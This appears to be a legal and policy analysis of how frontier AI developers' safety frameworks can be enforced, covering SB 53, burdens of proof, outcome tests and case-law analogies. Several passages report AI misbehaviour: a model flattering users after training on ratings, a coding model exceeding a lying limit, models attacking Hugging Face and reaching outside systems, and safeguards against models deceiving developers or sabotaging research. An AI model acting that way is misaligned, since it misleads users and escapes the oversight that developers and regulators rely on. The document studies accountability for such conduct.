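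The exemption for honest statements might shift the burden of proof to the developer on one point. California courts generally expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to show that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that sincerely misunderstood its own framework and therefore failed to follow it.

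California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Legislators originally set the maximum at $10 million and included no good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the Act for having no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

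New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have sued over the danger itself. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the Act close to California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act also creates an office to oversee developers, which may help the state notice breaches.

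Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The Commission therefore starts with more evidence than a US attorney general, although the public may see only a summary of the report or nothing. The Commission can also demand further documents and test the model itself. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

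Illinois has gone furthest towards having someone check developers' compliance. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An audit could reveal a skipped test even if no one had suspected it. But if the developer's own framework requires little, an auditor may truthfully report full compliance.

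### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days after the model's release, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by not applying safeguards that its framework required at that level. The safeguards are meant to protect against a misaligned model that, for example, deceives its developers or sabotages their research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this.

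OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly supports the Midas Project. In its table of thresholds, the safeguards listed for a model at High for cybersecurity include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", is in the next column, which describes the risk that a model with both abilities could get round the company's controls. A separate table partly supports OpenAI. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is at High in any category, which may mean that both conditions have to hold. A critic could equally read it as requiring a report for every model at High.

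The disputed line concerns internal use, so releasing the model to customers would not have triggered it. OpenAI's system card suggests that internal use was extensive, since it describes a large monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through standard tools. OpenAI acknowledges there that this monitoring, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the report its framework calls for. It also calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promises to clarify it. If the requirement applied, the Midas Project could prove much of its case from the system card.

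OpenAI's defence would then depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company says it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out this ability, because a less advanced predecessor already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. The system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. This supports the critics, though it does not show that the model could carry out a whole attack without direction.

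OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not found evidence of it. If it had applied the cybersecurity rule to autonomy too, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53 in February. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, for that purpose. In it, the company promises "appropriate" safety measures and calls most of its loss-of-control risk tiers exploratory, which would make a similar breach harder to prove. Gallagher describes the same pattern at Anthropic, which wrote a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 just before the Act took effect.

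The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Because they were later models, the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does undercut the same defence for the newer models. By early December, no penalty case over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public.

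### Getting the evidence out

The Codex dispute got as far as it did because OpenAI's unusually frank system card gave the Midas Project material to quote. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but these are exempt from the state's public records law, so a campaign group cannot get them through a records request.

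An attorney general can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before filing a case. California served one on OpenAI around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If the recipient objects or sends little, the state has to go to court to enforce the demand, which takes time. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California complained in its November lawsuit that OpenAI had answered with mostly public material and redacted messages.

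Someone who sues can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can uncover internal messages and test logs that don't appear in any published report. In US federal courts, however, a judge can dismiss the case before discovery begins if the claimant hasn't set out facts that make the claim plausible. A person who suspects that a test was skipped but cannot see the logs may therefore never be able to demand them. Companies can also ask the judge to keep what they hand over confidential, so later claimants may not be able to use it.

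Outside evaluators can find flaws without a lawsuit, but the developer usually decides what they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Evaluators can get more access when companies agree to it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

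Such a statement lets a challenger tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides a problem. Evaluators' own notes are also useful because they are a second copy of the evidence that the developer does not control, and a confidentiality contract generally does not stop a court from ordering an evaluator to produce them.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, leaders of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord commits them to working with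 an independent auditor or evaluator, and that no uniform rules govern the relationship.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that fears losing a client may hesitate to report a flaw, so a court would probably give less weight to its finding that there were no flaws.

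Evaluators and developers also disagreed over who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether major redactions were made.

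METR received employee-level access at Anthropic in October. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people could not audit the company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents and would never reach some of the material that contained flaws. Still, a small team with this access can check particular claims, such as whether a promised test took place, far better than an outsider who has only a system card.

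OpenAI had moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, and access to staff is one of the main advantages evaluators gain from working inside the company.

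### Destroyed or withheld evidence

Courts have long been able to infer that missing evidence would have hurt the side responsible for its absence. Lawyers now call this an adverse inference. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The goldsmith did not produce the jewel in court, so the judge told the jury to presume that the stones were of the finest quality that would fit the setting.

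US federal courts presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only in narrow circumstances. The party must have had a duty to keep the records because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have expected one, and must have lost them by failing to take reasonable steps. The court must also be unable to restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

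In Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, many of which were deleted automatically after a day. In 2023 he told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google. A developer that deleted test logs after receiving a subpoena would run a similar risk. If it deleted them on a routine schedule, before anyone had reason to expect a case, it probably would not. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents, but those versions may not include the underlying logs.

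If a party still has the evidence but disobeys a court order to hand it over, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established, for example that a test took place and the model failed it.

None of these remedies applies to a test that nobody ran, because there is no result to destroy or withhold. Under a milder California rule, courts should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. That rule might count against a developer that offered a substitute test when a direct one was available. OpenAI could answer that no direct test of long-range autonomy existed.

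## Showing that the flaw changed the decision

Some legal rules have an outcome test, which asks whether a flaw changed the decision, or might have. Suppose a campaigner obtains a developer's logs and proves that the company ran an important evaluation badly. Under these rules, the company can admit the flaw and still have a complete defence by answering that it would have released the model anyway.

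One argument for an outcome test is that every review has flaws. OpenAI left out a few hacking challenges when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and if every gap like that could overturn a release, companies would have to repeat reviews that would have ended the same way. But an outcome test is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what proper testing would have found, and then what the people in charge would have done about it.

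### Versions of the outcome test

Judges and legislators can choose between several versions, which run roughly from the hardest for the challenger to the easiest.

1. The challenger must show that the decision would have been different, usually to the more-likely-than-not standard.
2. The challenger must show that there is good reason to think the decision might have been different. A convicted defendant in the US who blames an incompetent lawyer needs a "reasonable probability" of a better result, which the US Supreme Court set below more likely than not in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984).
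3. The developer must show that the decision would have been the same. US employers face this rule when hostility to a union played a part in a dismissal, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *NLRB v. Transportation Management* (1983). The standard can also be higher. Under the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, judges in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy against a public body if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different. In practice the public body has to supply the evidence for that, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026).
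4. The flaw alone is enough, and nobody asks about the decision. California can fine a developer under SB 53 on this basis.

A flaw can be important without changing the decision. Lawyers call a fact material if a reasonable decision-maker would have cared about it. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), which concerned what companies must tell shareholders before a vote, the US Supreme Court asked whether there was a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think the missing fact important. The challenger did not have to show that the fact would have changed a vote. Similarly, a safety panel would want to know that a test had used outdated tools, even if it would still have recommended release after a better test. Materiality is therefore easier to prove than an effect on the decision, because the challenger only has to show what a reasonable panel would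 care about. SB 53 bans "materially" false statements, so an attorney general who sued over one would probably have to prove that the statement was important, but not that it affected the release.

Showing that a flaw changed a decision also does not show that it caused an injury. In *Chester v. Afshar* (House of Lords, 2004), a surgeon failed to warn a patient about a small risk of nerve damage, and she suffered that damage. If warned, she would have postponed the operation, but the risk would have been the same on any other day. The majority ruled in her favour, but Lord Bingham, dissenting, thought the missing warning had not caused her injury in any ordinary sense. Similarly, a company might have responded to a sound test by delaying a release for a month and then putting out the same model, with the same danger to users.

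### A worked example

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to hold back any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of hacking ability. Its staff test a new model with outdated tools, the model scores 14 per cent, and the company releases it. A challenger later proves that the tools were outdated.

To apply an outcome test, a judge needs to know how likely a sound test would have been to give a score above 20 per cent. Suppose the company tested its earlier models with both old and current tools, and the current ones raised the score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best guess for the new model is then 19 per cent. If the gains follow a bell curve, the chance of a score above 20 per cent is about 40 per cent.

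The judge also needs to know how likely the company was to act on such a score, since its leaders might have overruled the framework or decided that other safeguards were enough. Suppose the company's minutes and past decisions suggest a 70 per cent chance that it would have held the model back after seeing one. If a score below the limit would never have stopped the release, the chance that the flaw changed the decision is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent.

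A challenger who has to show that a different decision was more likely than not loses, because 28 per cent is less than half. Moving the burden of proof to the company at the same standard doesn't change the result, because the chance of the same decision is 72 per cent. But if the company has to show that the same decision was "highly likely", and the judge takes this to mean at least 80 per cent, then 72 per cent is too low and the challenger wins.

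All of these numbers are assumptions. Courts attach no percentage to "highly likely" or "reasonable probability", and few companies have made enough decisions of this kind to support a figure like 70 per cent. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, a British government guide, gives some support for reading "highly likely" as 80 per cent, since it uses the phrase for probabilities of about 80 to 90 per cent. The guide is for intelligence analysts and does not bind judges, but any reading above 72 per cent would give the same result here.

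The answer also depends on what counts as a different decision. OpenAI's advisory panel, for example, can recommend conditions as well as release or refusal. Suppose that after a high score the company in the example would have had a 70 per cent chance of holding the model, a 25 per cent chance of releasing it with stronger safeguards, and a 5 per cent chance of releasing it unchanged. If releasing it with stronger safeguards counts as a different decision, the chance that the flaw changed the decision rises from 28 to 38 per cent.

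A challenger may also want to combine several flaws. Suppose the company made mistakes in three tests of unrelated abilities, and each had a 40 per cent chance of crossing its limit if done properly. The chance that at least one would have crossed is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. If there was a 70 per cent chance that the company would have held the model after one or more bad scores, the chance of a different decision is about 55 per cent. The challenger would win even under the hardest version of the test, but would lose if the judge considered each flaw separately.

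### Companies that would have released anyway

A company that ignores its own framework has a better defence under an outcome test than one that follows it. If a second company had the same model and the same botched test, but there was only a 20 per cent chance that its leaders would have held the model back, the chance of a changed decision would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. This company could show that the same decision was 92 per cent likely, which meets even the "highly likely" standard that the more careful company failed.

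Better evidence about the model does not solve this problem. Even if a challenger proved with certainty that a sound test would have given a score above the limit, the chance that the second company would have decided differently would still be only 20 per cent. In general, a challenger who must show that a different decision was more likely than not cannot win against a company that would have ignored a bad score at least half the time, however bad the score.

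xAI has released a model with a bad score in hand, the coding model that had exceeded its limit on lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework made this limit a condition of deployment, with no exception for particular uses. xAI's explanation was that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. If a faulty test had hidden the score, a challenger could hardly have claimed that the fault changed the decision, since xAI went ahead knowing the score. One release does not prove what xAI would do with a general-purpose model, and xAI (2026) has since adopted a new framework, effective from 30 June. But a company's lawyers would certainly cite such a precedent.

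By contrast, a company's past caution can help a challenger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. A month later, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A challenger could cite both decisions to argue that OpenAI acts on bad results, and that it would have stopped some other release if a faulty test had not hidden a bad result.

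### When nobody can run the missing test

Sometimes the simplest way to find out what a sound test would have shown is to run it. If the first company in the example repeated its test with current tools and the model scored 24 per cent, the chance that a sound test would have changed the decision would rise from 28 to 70 per cent. If the model scored 17 per cent, that chance would fall to about zero. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this, because a company that keeps a copy of the model and the test set-up can repeat most automated tests years later.

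Other tests can never be repeated. A developer may have deleted the version it tested. It may also have changed the safeguards several times since, as OpenAI did while the UK AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.5. Trials with human volunteers are also hard to repeat. When Anthropic compared people who had Claude Opus 4's help with people who had only the internet, the result depended partly on what was online in early 2025.

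If the judge has no basis for any estimate, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The table compares this situation with those of the two companies above, taking "good reason to think the decision might have been different" to mean a chance of at least 20 per cent.

| Rule | 28 per cent chance of a different decision | 8 per cent chance | No basis for an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger must show that a different decision was more likely than not | Company wins | Company wins | Company wins |
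| Challenger must show that the decision might have been different | Challenger wins | Company wins | Company wins |
| Company must show that the same decision was more likely than not | Company wins | Company wins | Challenger wins |
| Company must show that the same decision was highly likely | Challenger wins | Company wins | Challenger wins |
| The flaw alone is enough | Challenger wins | Challenger wins | Challenger wins |

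The order from hardest to easiest is therefore only approximate. A challenger with solid evidence of a 28 per cent chance of a different decision would prefer a test that requires the challenger to show that the decision might have been different to one that requires the company to show that the same decision was more likely than not. A challenger with no evidence would prefer the second test.

The rule also affects whether anyone repeats the test, which only the company can easily do. If the challenger has to show that a different decision was more likely than not, the company is already winning, because that probability is only 28 per cent. A new test would give it a 40 per cent chance of losing. If the company has to show that the same decision was highly likely, it is already losing, and a new test would give it a 60 per cent chance of winning.

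The argument for making the company bear the loss is that it caused the uncertainty. In *Strickland*, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that evidence of harm to a defendant may be missing because the lawyer was incompetent. Similarly, evidence that a flaw changed a decision may be missing because the developer failed to run a test. However, when the Supreme Court made employers bear this risk in the union case, it stressed that they had knowingly acted from an illegal motive. A tester who used outdated tools may have made an honest mistake. Putting the burden on a developer that skipped a test it had promised seems easier to justify than putting it on one that ran the test imperfectly.

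### Whose decision counts

Even a perfect rerun of the test would not show what the company would have done with the result. A judge could ask what the actual executives would have done, or what a developer that followed its own framework would have done.

Asking what the actual executives would have done keeps the inquiry factual. If the flaw made no difference to their decision, the company wins. The evidence would be minutes, past decisions and the executives' testimony. The executives have a legal reason to say that they would have released the model regardless, but that would mean publicly admitting they would have ignored their own safety limit. They may also honestly misremember how worried they were. English judges reviewing government decisions insist on evidence from the decision-maker and avoid guessing what it would have done, as the UK Human Rights Blog explains.

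If the judge instead assumes that the company would have followed its framework, and the framework requires it to hold any model above the limit, the chance that it would have acted on a high score is 100 per cent. The chance of a changed decision becomes 40 per cent for both the careful company and the careless one, so a company no longer benefits from ignoring its framework. A challenger who has to show that a different decision was more likely than not still loses, but a company that has to show that the same decision was highly likely now loses, however careless its leaders were. *Strickland* similarly assumes a conscientious decision-maker and disregards the actual judge's habits. In English medical negligence law, a patient can show either that the doctor who failed to attend would have given the necessary treatment or that a doctor doing the job properly would have had to give it.

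Critics can fairly call this approach a fiction, since it may penalise a company whose leaders would have released the model even without the mistake. The reply is that the company told the public it would follow the framework, so it should not be able to defend itself by proving that it would have broken its word.

A bigger practical problem is that many frameworks are unclear about what the company must do. Under its rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that under the same revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A judge deciding what a company that faithfully followed those rules would have done might therefore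 have to investigate what its rivals had on the market at the time, and might conclude that the company would have released the model anyway.

xAI's 2025 framework was much more definite. Besides its limit on lying, it required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in its tests. A challenger who could show that a sound test would have exceeded that limit would have had little left to prove about what the framework required. Companies that write clear limits are thus easier to hold to them than companies that promise sufficient safeguards.

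A company might also dispute whether a judge should use its framework at all. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The company could argue that such a voluntary promise does not show what it would have done, let alone what the law required.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update is a rare case of a company supplying evidence about the outcome itself. The update, released in April 2025, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

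Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, report that OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT. One, known internally as HH, stood out in a trial with a small number of users, and employees said users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were still working on one, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

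OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch to catch problems that automated tests might miss. The company says none of them explicitly raised sycophancy, even those who felt something was off, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but that "performance metrics won out over vibes".

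The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A challenger might say that the flaw was the missing sycophancy test. A sound test would very probably have found the problem, since ordinary users noticed it within two days. It is much less certain what OpenAI would have done about a bad score. It withdrew the update quickly and called the launch a mistake, which suggests that it would have held the update back if it had understood the problem. But it acted after a public outcry, which a test score before launch would not have caused. It had also launched the update despite its testers' doubts, at a time when a bad score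 of this kind did not normally block a launch.

The version that OpenAI restored is further evidence against the challenger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding by restoring an earlier one. The company was apparently willing to tolerate some flattery to keep those gains, even after it knew about the problem.

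If a sound test had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the flattery, and OpenAI had a 50 per cent chance of acting on it, the chance of a different decision would be 45 per cent. If OpenAI had a 60 per cent chance of acting, it would be 54 per cent. The evidence does not clearly favour either figure, so the burden of proof might decide this case even at the more-likely-than-not standard, which is unusual.

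The challenger could instead argue that the flaw was giving too little weight to the testers. By OpenAI's account, it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions alone, despite good test results. Giving those impressions enough weight would have meant holding the update back, so proving the flaw would almost prove that it changed the decision. The harder task would be proving that this was a flaw, since no rule in April 2025 required OpenAI to put its testers' impressions ahead of its measurements. OpenAI promised only afterwards to block launches on such grounds even when trial results look good.

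OpenAI published this account on 2 May 2025. Nearly four months later, it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. A company already facing such a suit would probably have let its lawyers decide how much to say about why it launched an update. US federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later fix to prove negligence, so OpenAI might be able to keep the rollback out of evidence for that purpose. It would have more trouble excluding its published explanation of why it had released the update.

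## How courts have divided the outcome question in other fields

In disputes over veterans' benefits, a railway, a flood scheme, police cameras and medicines, courts have had to work out what a decision-maker would have done without a mistake. The challenger had usually shown that a public authority skipped or mishandled a required step, and the court then had to decide who should lose if nobody could tell whether the step would have changed the decision.

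### Veterans' benefits in the United States

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered the cases of two veterans whom the Department of Veterans Affairs had refused disability benefits. Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka explosion near his face in 1944 had later caused him to lose the sight in his right eye. Patricia Simmons had lost hearing after working close to military aircraft. The law required the department to tell applicants what further evidence they needed, which parts the department would obtain and which parts they had to supply. The department told Sanders what he needed but not who had to provide it. It gave Simmons only general advice about proving a hearing injury, although it already accepted that her injury came from her service and the dispute was about how bad it had become.

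A federal appeals court had presumed that any such error was harmful. To rebut the presumption, the department had to show, for example, that the veteran already knew what the letter should have said, or that the law ruled out the benefit regardless of the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three. Justice Breyer gave three reasons. First, the presumption was too rigid, because judges would have to reopen a case even when the file made it obvious that the error had made no difference. Second, the department would have to prove things that are almost impossible to prove, such as what Sanders knew, or that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. Third, the person who challenges a decision in a civil case normally has to show that the error did harm. The Court had placed that burden on the government only in criminal cases, where a person's liberty is at stake.

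Breyer did not think the burden was heavy. Often the circumstances alone show that an error mattered. When they don't, the challenger has to explain how it did harm. Sanders lost because he had never said what extra evidence a proper letter would have led him to find. Simmons had a better case, since her hearing had kept getting worse and she had missed an examination that might have shown how much. The Court sent her case back for reconsideration. It also said that judges may give some weight to what experience has taught them about which errors usually do harm, as long as they do not turn it into a fixed rule.

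Breyer also argued that the person seeking to overturn a decision is usually at least as well placed as the other side to explain how an error hurt them. That is reasonable for Sanders, who knew better than anyone what evidence he would have looked for, but much less so for someone who complains that an organisation failed to examine its own product.

Justice Souter, writing for the three dissenters, denied that civil cases follow a single rule. Some courts already put the burden on an agency that makes a regulation without any of the required public consultation. The law also requires the veterans' department to help applicants and give them the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is evenly balanced, so he saw no reason to take that advantage away in court. He cited recent cases in which the department had shown that its errors were harmless, and argued that bearing the burden would give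 it a strong incentive to send proper letters. Breyer was more worried about the incentives of the people suing, and thought that overturning decisions because of harmless errors encouraged abuse of the courts.

### The Utah railway

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but still lets agencies approve harmful projects. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's study covered the effects of building and running the line, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the approval.

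The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It held that the study was adequate because the Board did not have to analyse separate projects that it did not regulate, and that judges should defer heavily to agencies on how much a study covers. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that even if a study falls short, a court need not cancel the approval "absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" if it had added more to the study. He reasoned that the Act requires only a report, which is one input into the agency's decision, so a court should ask whether the decision itself was reasonable and reasonably explained. He complained that opponents were using the Act to delay projects that complied with every other environmental law.

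The word "might" favours challengers, who would not need to show that a refusal was likely. But if there must be some reason to think a refusal was possible, the challenger probably has to supply it. IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), by a think tank that wants faster building permits, points out that Kavanaugh did not say who has the burden or how much evidence is enough. The passage also does not bind lower courts, because the Court had found no flaw. IFP doubts that it will change much, since *Shinseki* had already told judges to disregard harmless errors and many still cancelled approvals without asking whether the error mattered.

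IFP illustrates the stakes with a power line across the James River in Virginia. The line began supplying electricity to 600,000 customers in February 2019. Three days later, a federal appeals court cancelled its permit, ruling that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the line's effects more fully. That left seventeen steel towers standing in the river without legal authority. A trial judge later let them stay while the Corps did the study. If he had decided otherwise, the company might have had to take them down and then put them back in the same place.

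The power line is a good reason to ask whether a flaw mattered before cancelling anything. It also shows how an outcome test can favour whoever acts fastest. An agency that might have chosen another route in 2017 is very unlikely to choose one after the towers are up, so a judge has to ask what the agency would have decided then, ignoring later events.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result in the railway case for a narrower reason. Railways must carry whatever lawful cargo customers bring them, so the Board had no power to refuse a line because of what oil companies would do with it. More information about drilling therefore could not have changed the decision. This is the easiest kind of outcome argument to prove, because it depends on the agency's legal powers and requires no guess about what officials would have thought.

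The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) criticises the Court for leaving the adequacy of the study to the agency's discretion. The Act requires a "detailed" statement, and the judges could have decided for themselves what "detailed" means. According to the comment, the Court gave no principle for choosing between the two approaches, so it can now decide statute by statute how much deference an agency gets.

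### Did agencies win more often afterwards?

Agencies won 9 of the 16 federal appeals (56 per cent) decided under the Act in 2025 before the railway ruling, according to *2025 NEPA Case Law Update*, by Danko, Smith and colleagues. The paper lists 13 decisions from later that year, but in one of them the majority did not rule on the Act, according to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner. Agencies won 11 of the other 12 (92 per cent) and partly won the remaining one. Fred Wagner, who worked on both counts, had been a lawyer in the railway case. *Recent U.S. Case Law in a Year of Change* (Danko, 2026) reports that agencies won all four appeals decided in 2026 up to 21 May.

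The mix of cases does not explain the change. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, won all of its appeals in 2025 and was involved in a larger share of the later cases. But excluding its cases, agencies still went from winning 6 of 13 to winning 7 of 8.

The comparison is flawed because early 2025 was an unusually bad time for agencies. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that they won about 80 per cent of appeals between 2013 and 2022. If their chance in each case were still 80 per cent, they would win at least 11 out of 12 more than a quarter of the time by luck alone. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of decisions, including some from trial courts, found that agencies had won just over 80 per cent. That is no higher than the older rate, although the older rate covers only appeals,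 a limitation that Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* criticises.

Judges have changed how they write about these cases. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports that the appeals court that had blocked the railway later upheld a gas pipeline in Tennessee and said that the era of searching review had ended or should end.

None of these figures measures the effect of Kavanaugh's remark about cancelling approvals. Agencies mostly won because judges found nothing wrong with the study, so they didn't have to ask whether a flaw had changed the decision. When courts do find a flaw, WilmerHale says, they now tend to send the study back for correction and leave the approval in force if the error was limited and cancelling the approval would do serious damage. Courts were already doing this. Danko and colleagues found three appeals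 in 2025 about what should follow from an error, none of them among the 13 later decisions, and the courts left the agency's action in place in all three. Courts still cancel some decisions. Since the railway case, a federal court in Washington State has thrown out a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on.

Congress may settle the matter itself. Under the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, a judge who found a study flawed could only send it back to the agency, which would have at most 180 days to correct it. The approval would stand however serious the flaw. One of several milder reforms that IFP discusses would let a court cancel an approval only if the challenger had shown, in comments on the draft study, that the error would probably have changed the decision. That burden would be even harder to meet than the one in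 *Shinseki*, because the challenger would have to make the case before the agency decided.

### The Rhine flood scheme

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same question in *Gemeinde Altrip, Gebrüder Hört GbR, Willi Schneider v Land Rheinland-Pfalz* (*Altrip*, 2013). A German regional authority had approved a flood-retention scheme on more than 320 hectares of former Rhine floodplain. The town of Altrip, a company and a local man, all of whom owned or rented land there, argued that the environmental assessment was inadequate. German courts would normally rule for them only if they showed that the decision might well have been different without the flaw. A German statute also seemed to allow challenges only where the authority had carried out no assessment at all. Germany's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether these rules were compatible with a directive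 that entitles the public to wide access to the courts.

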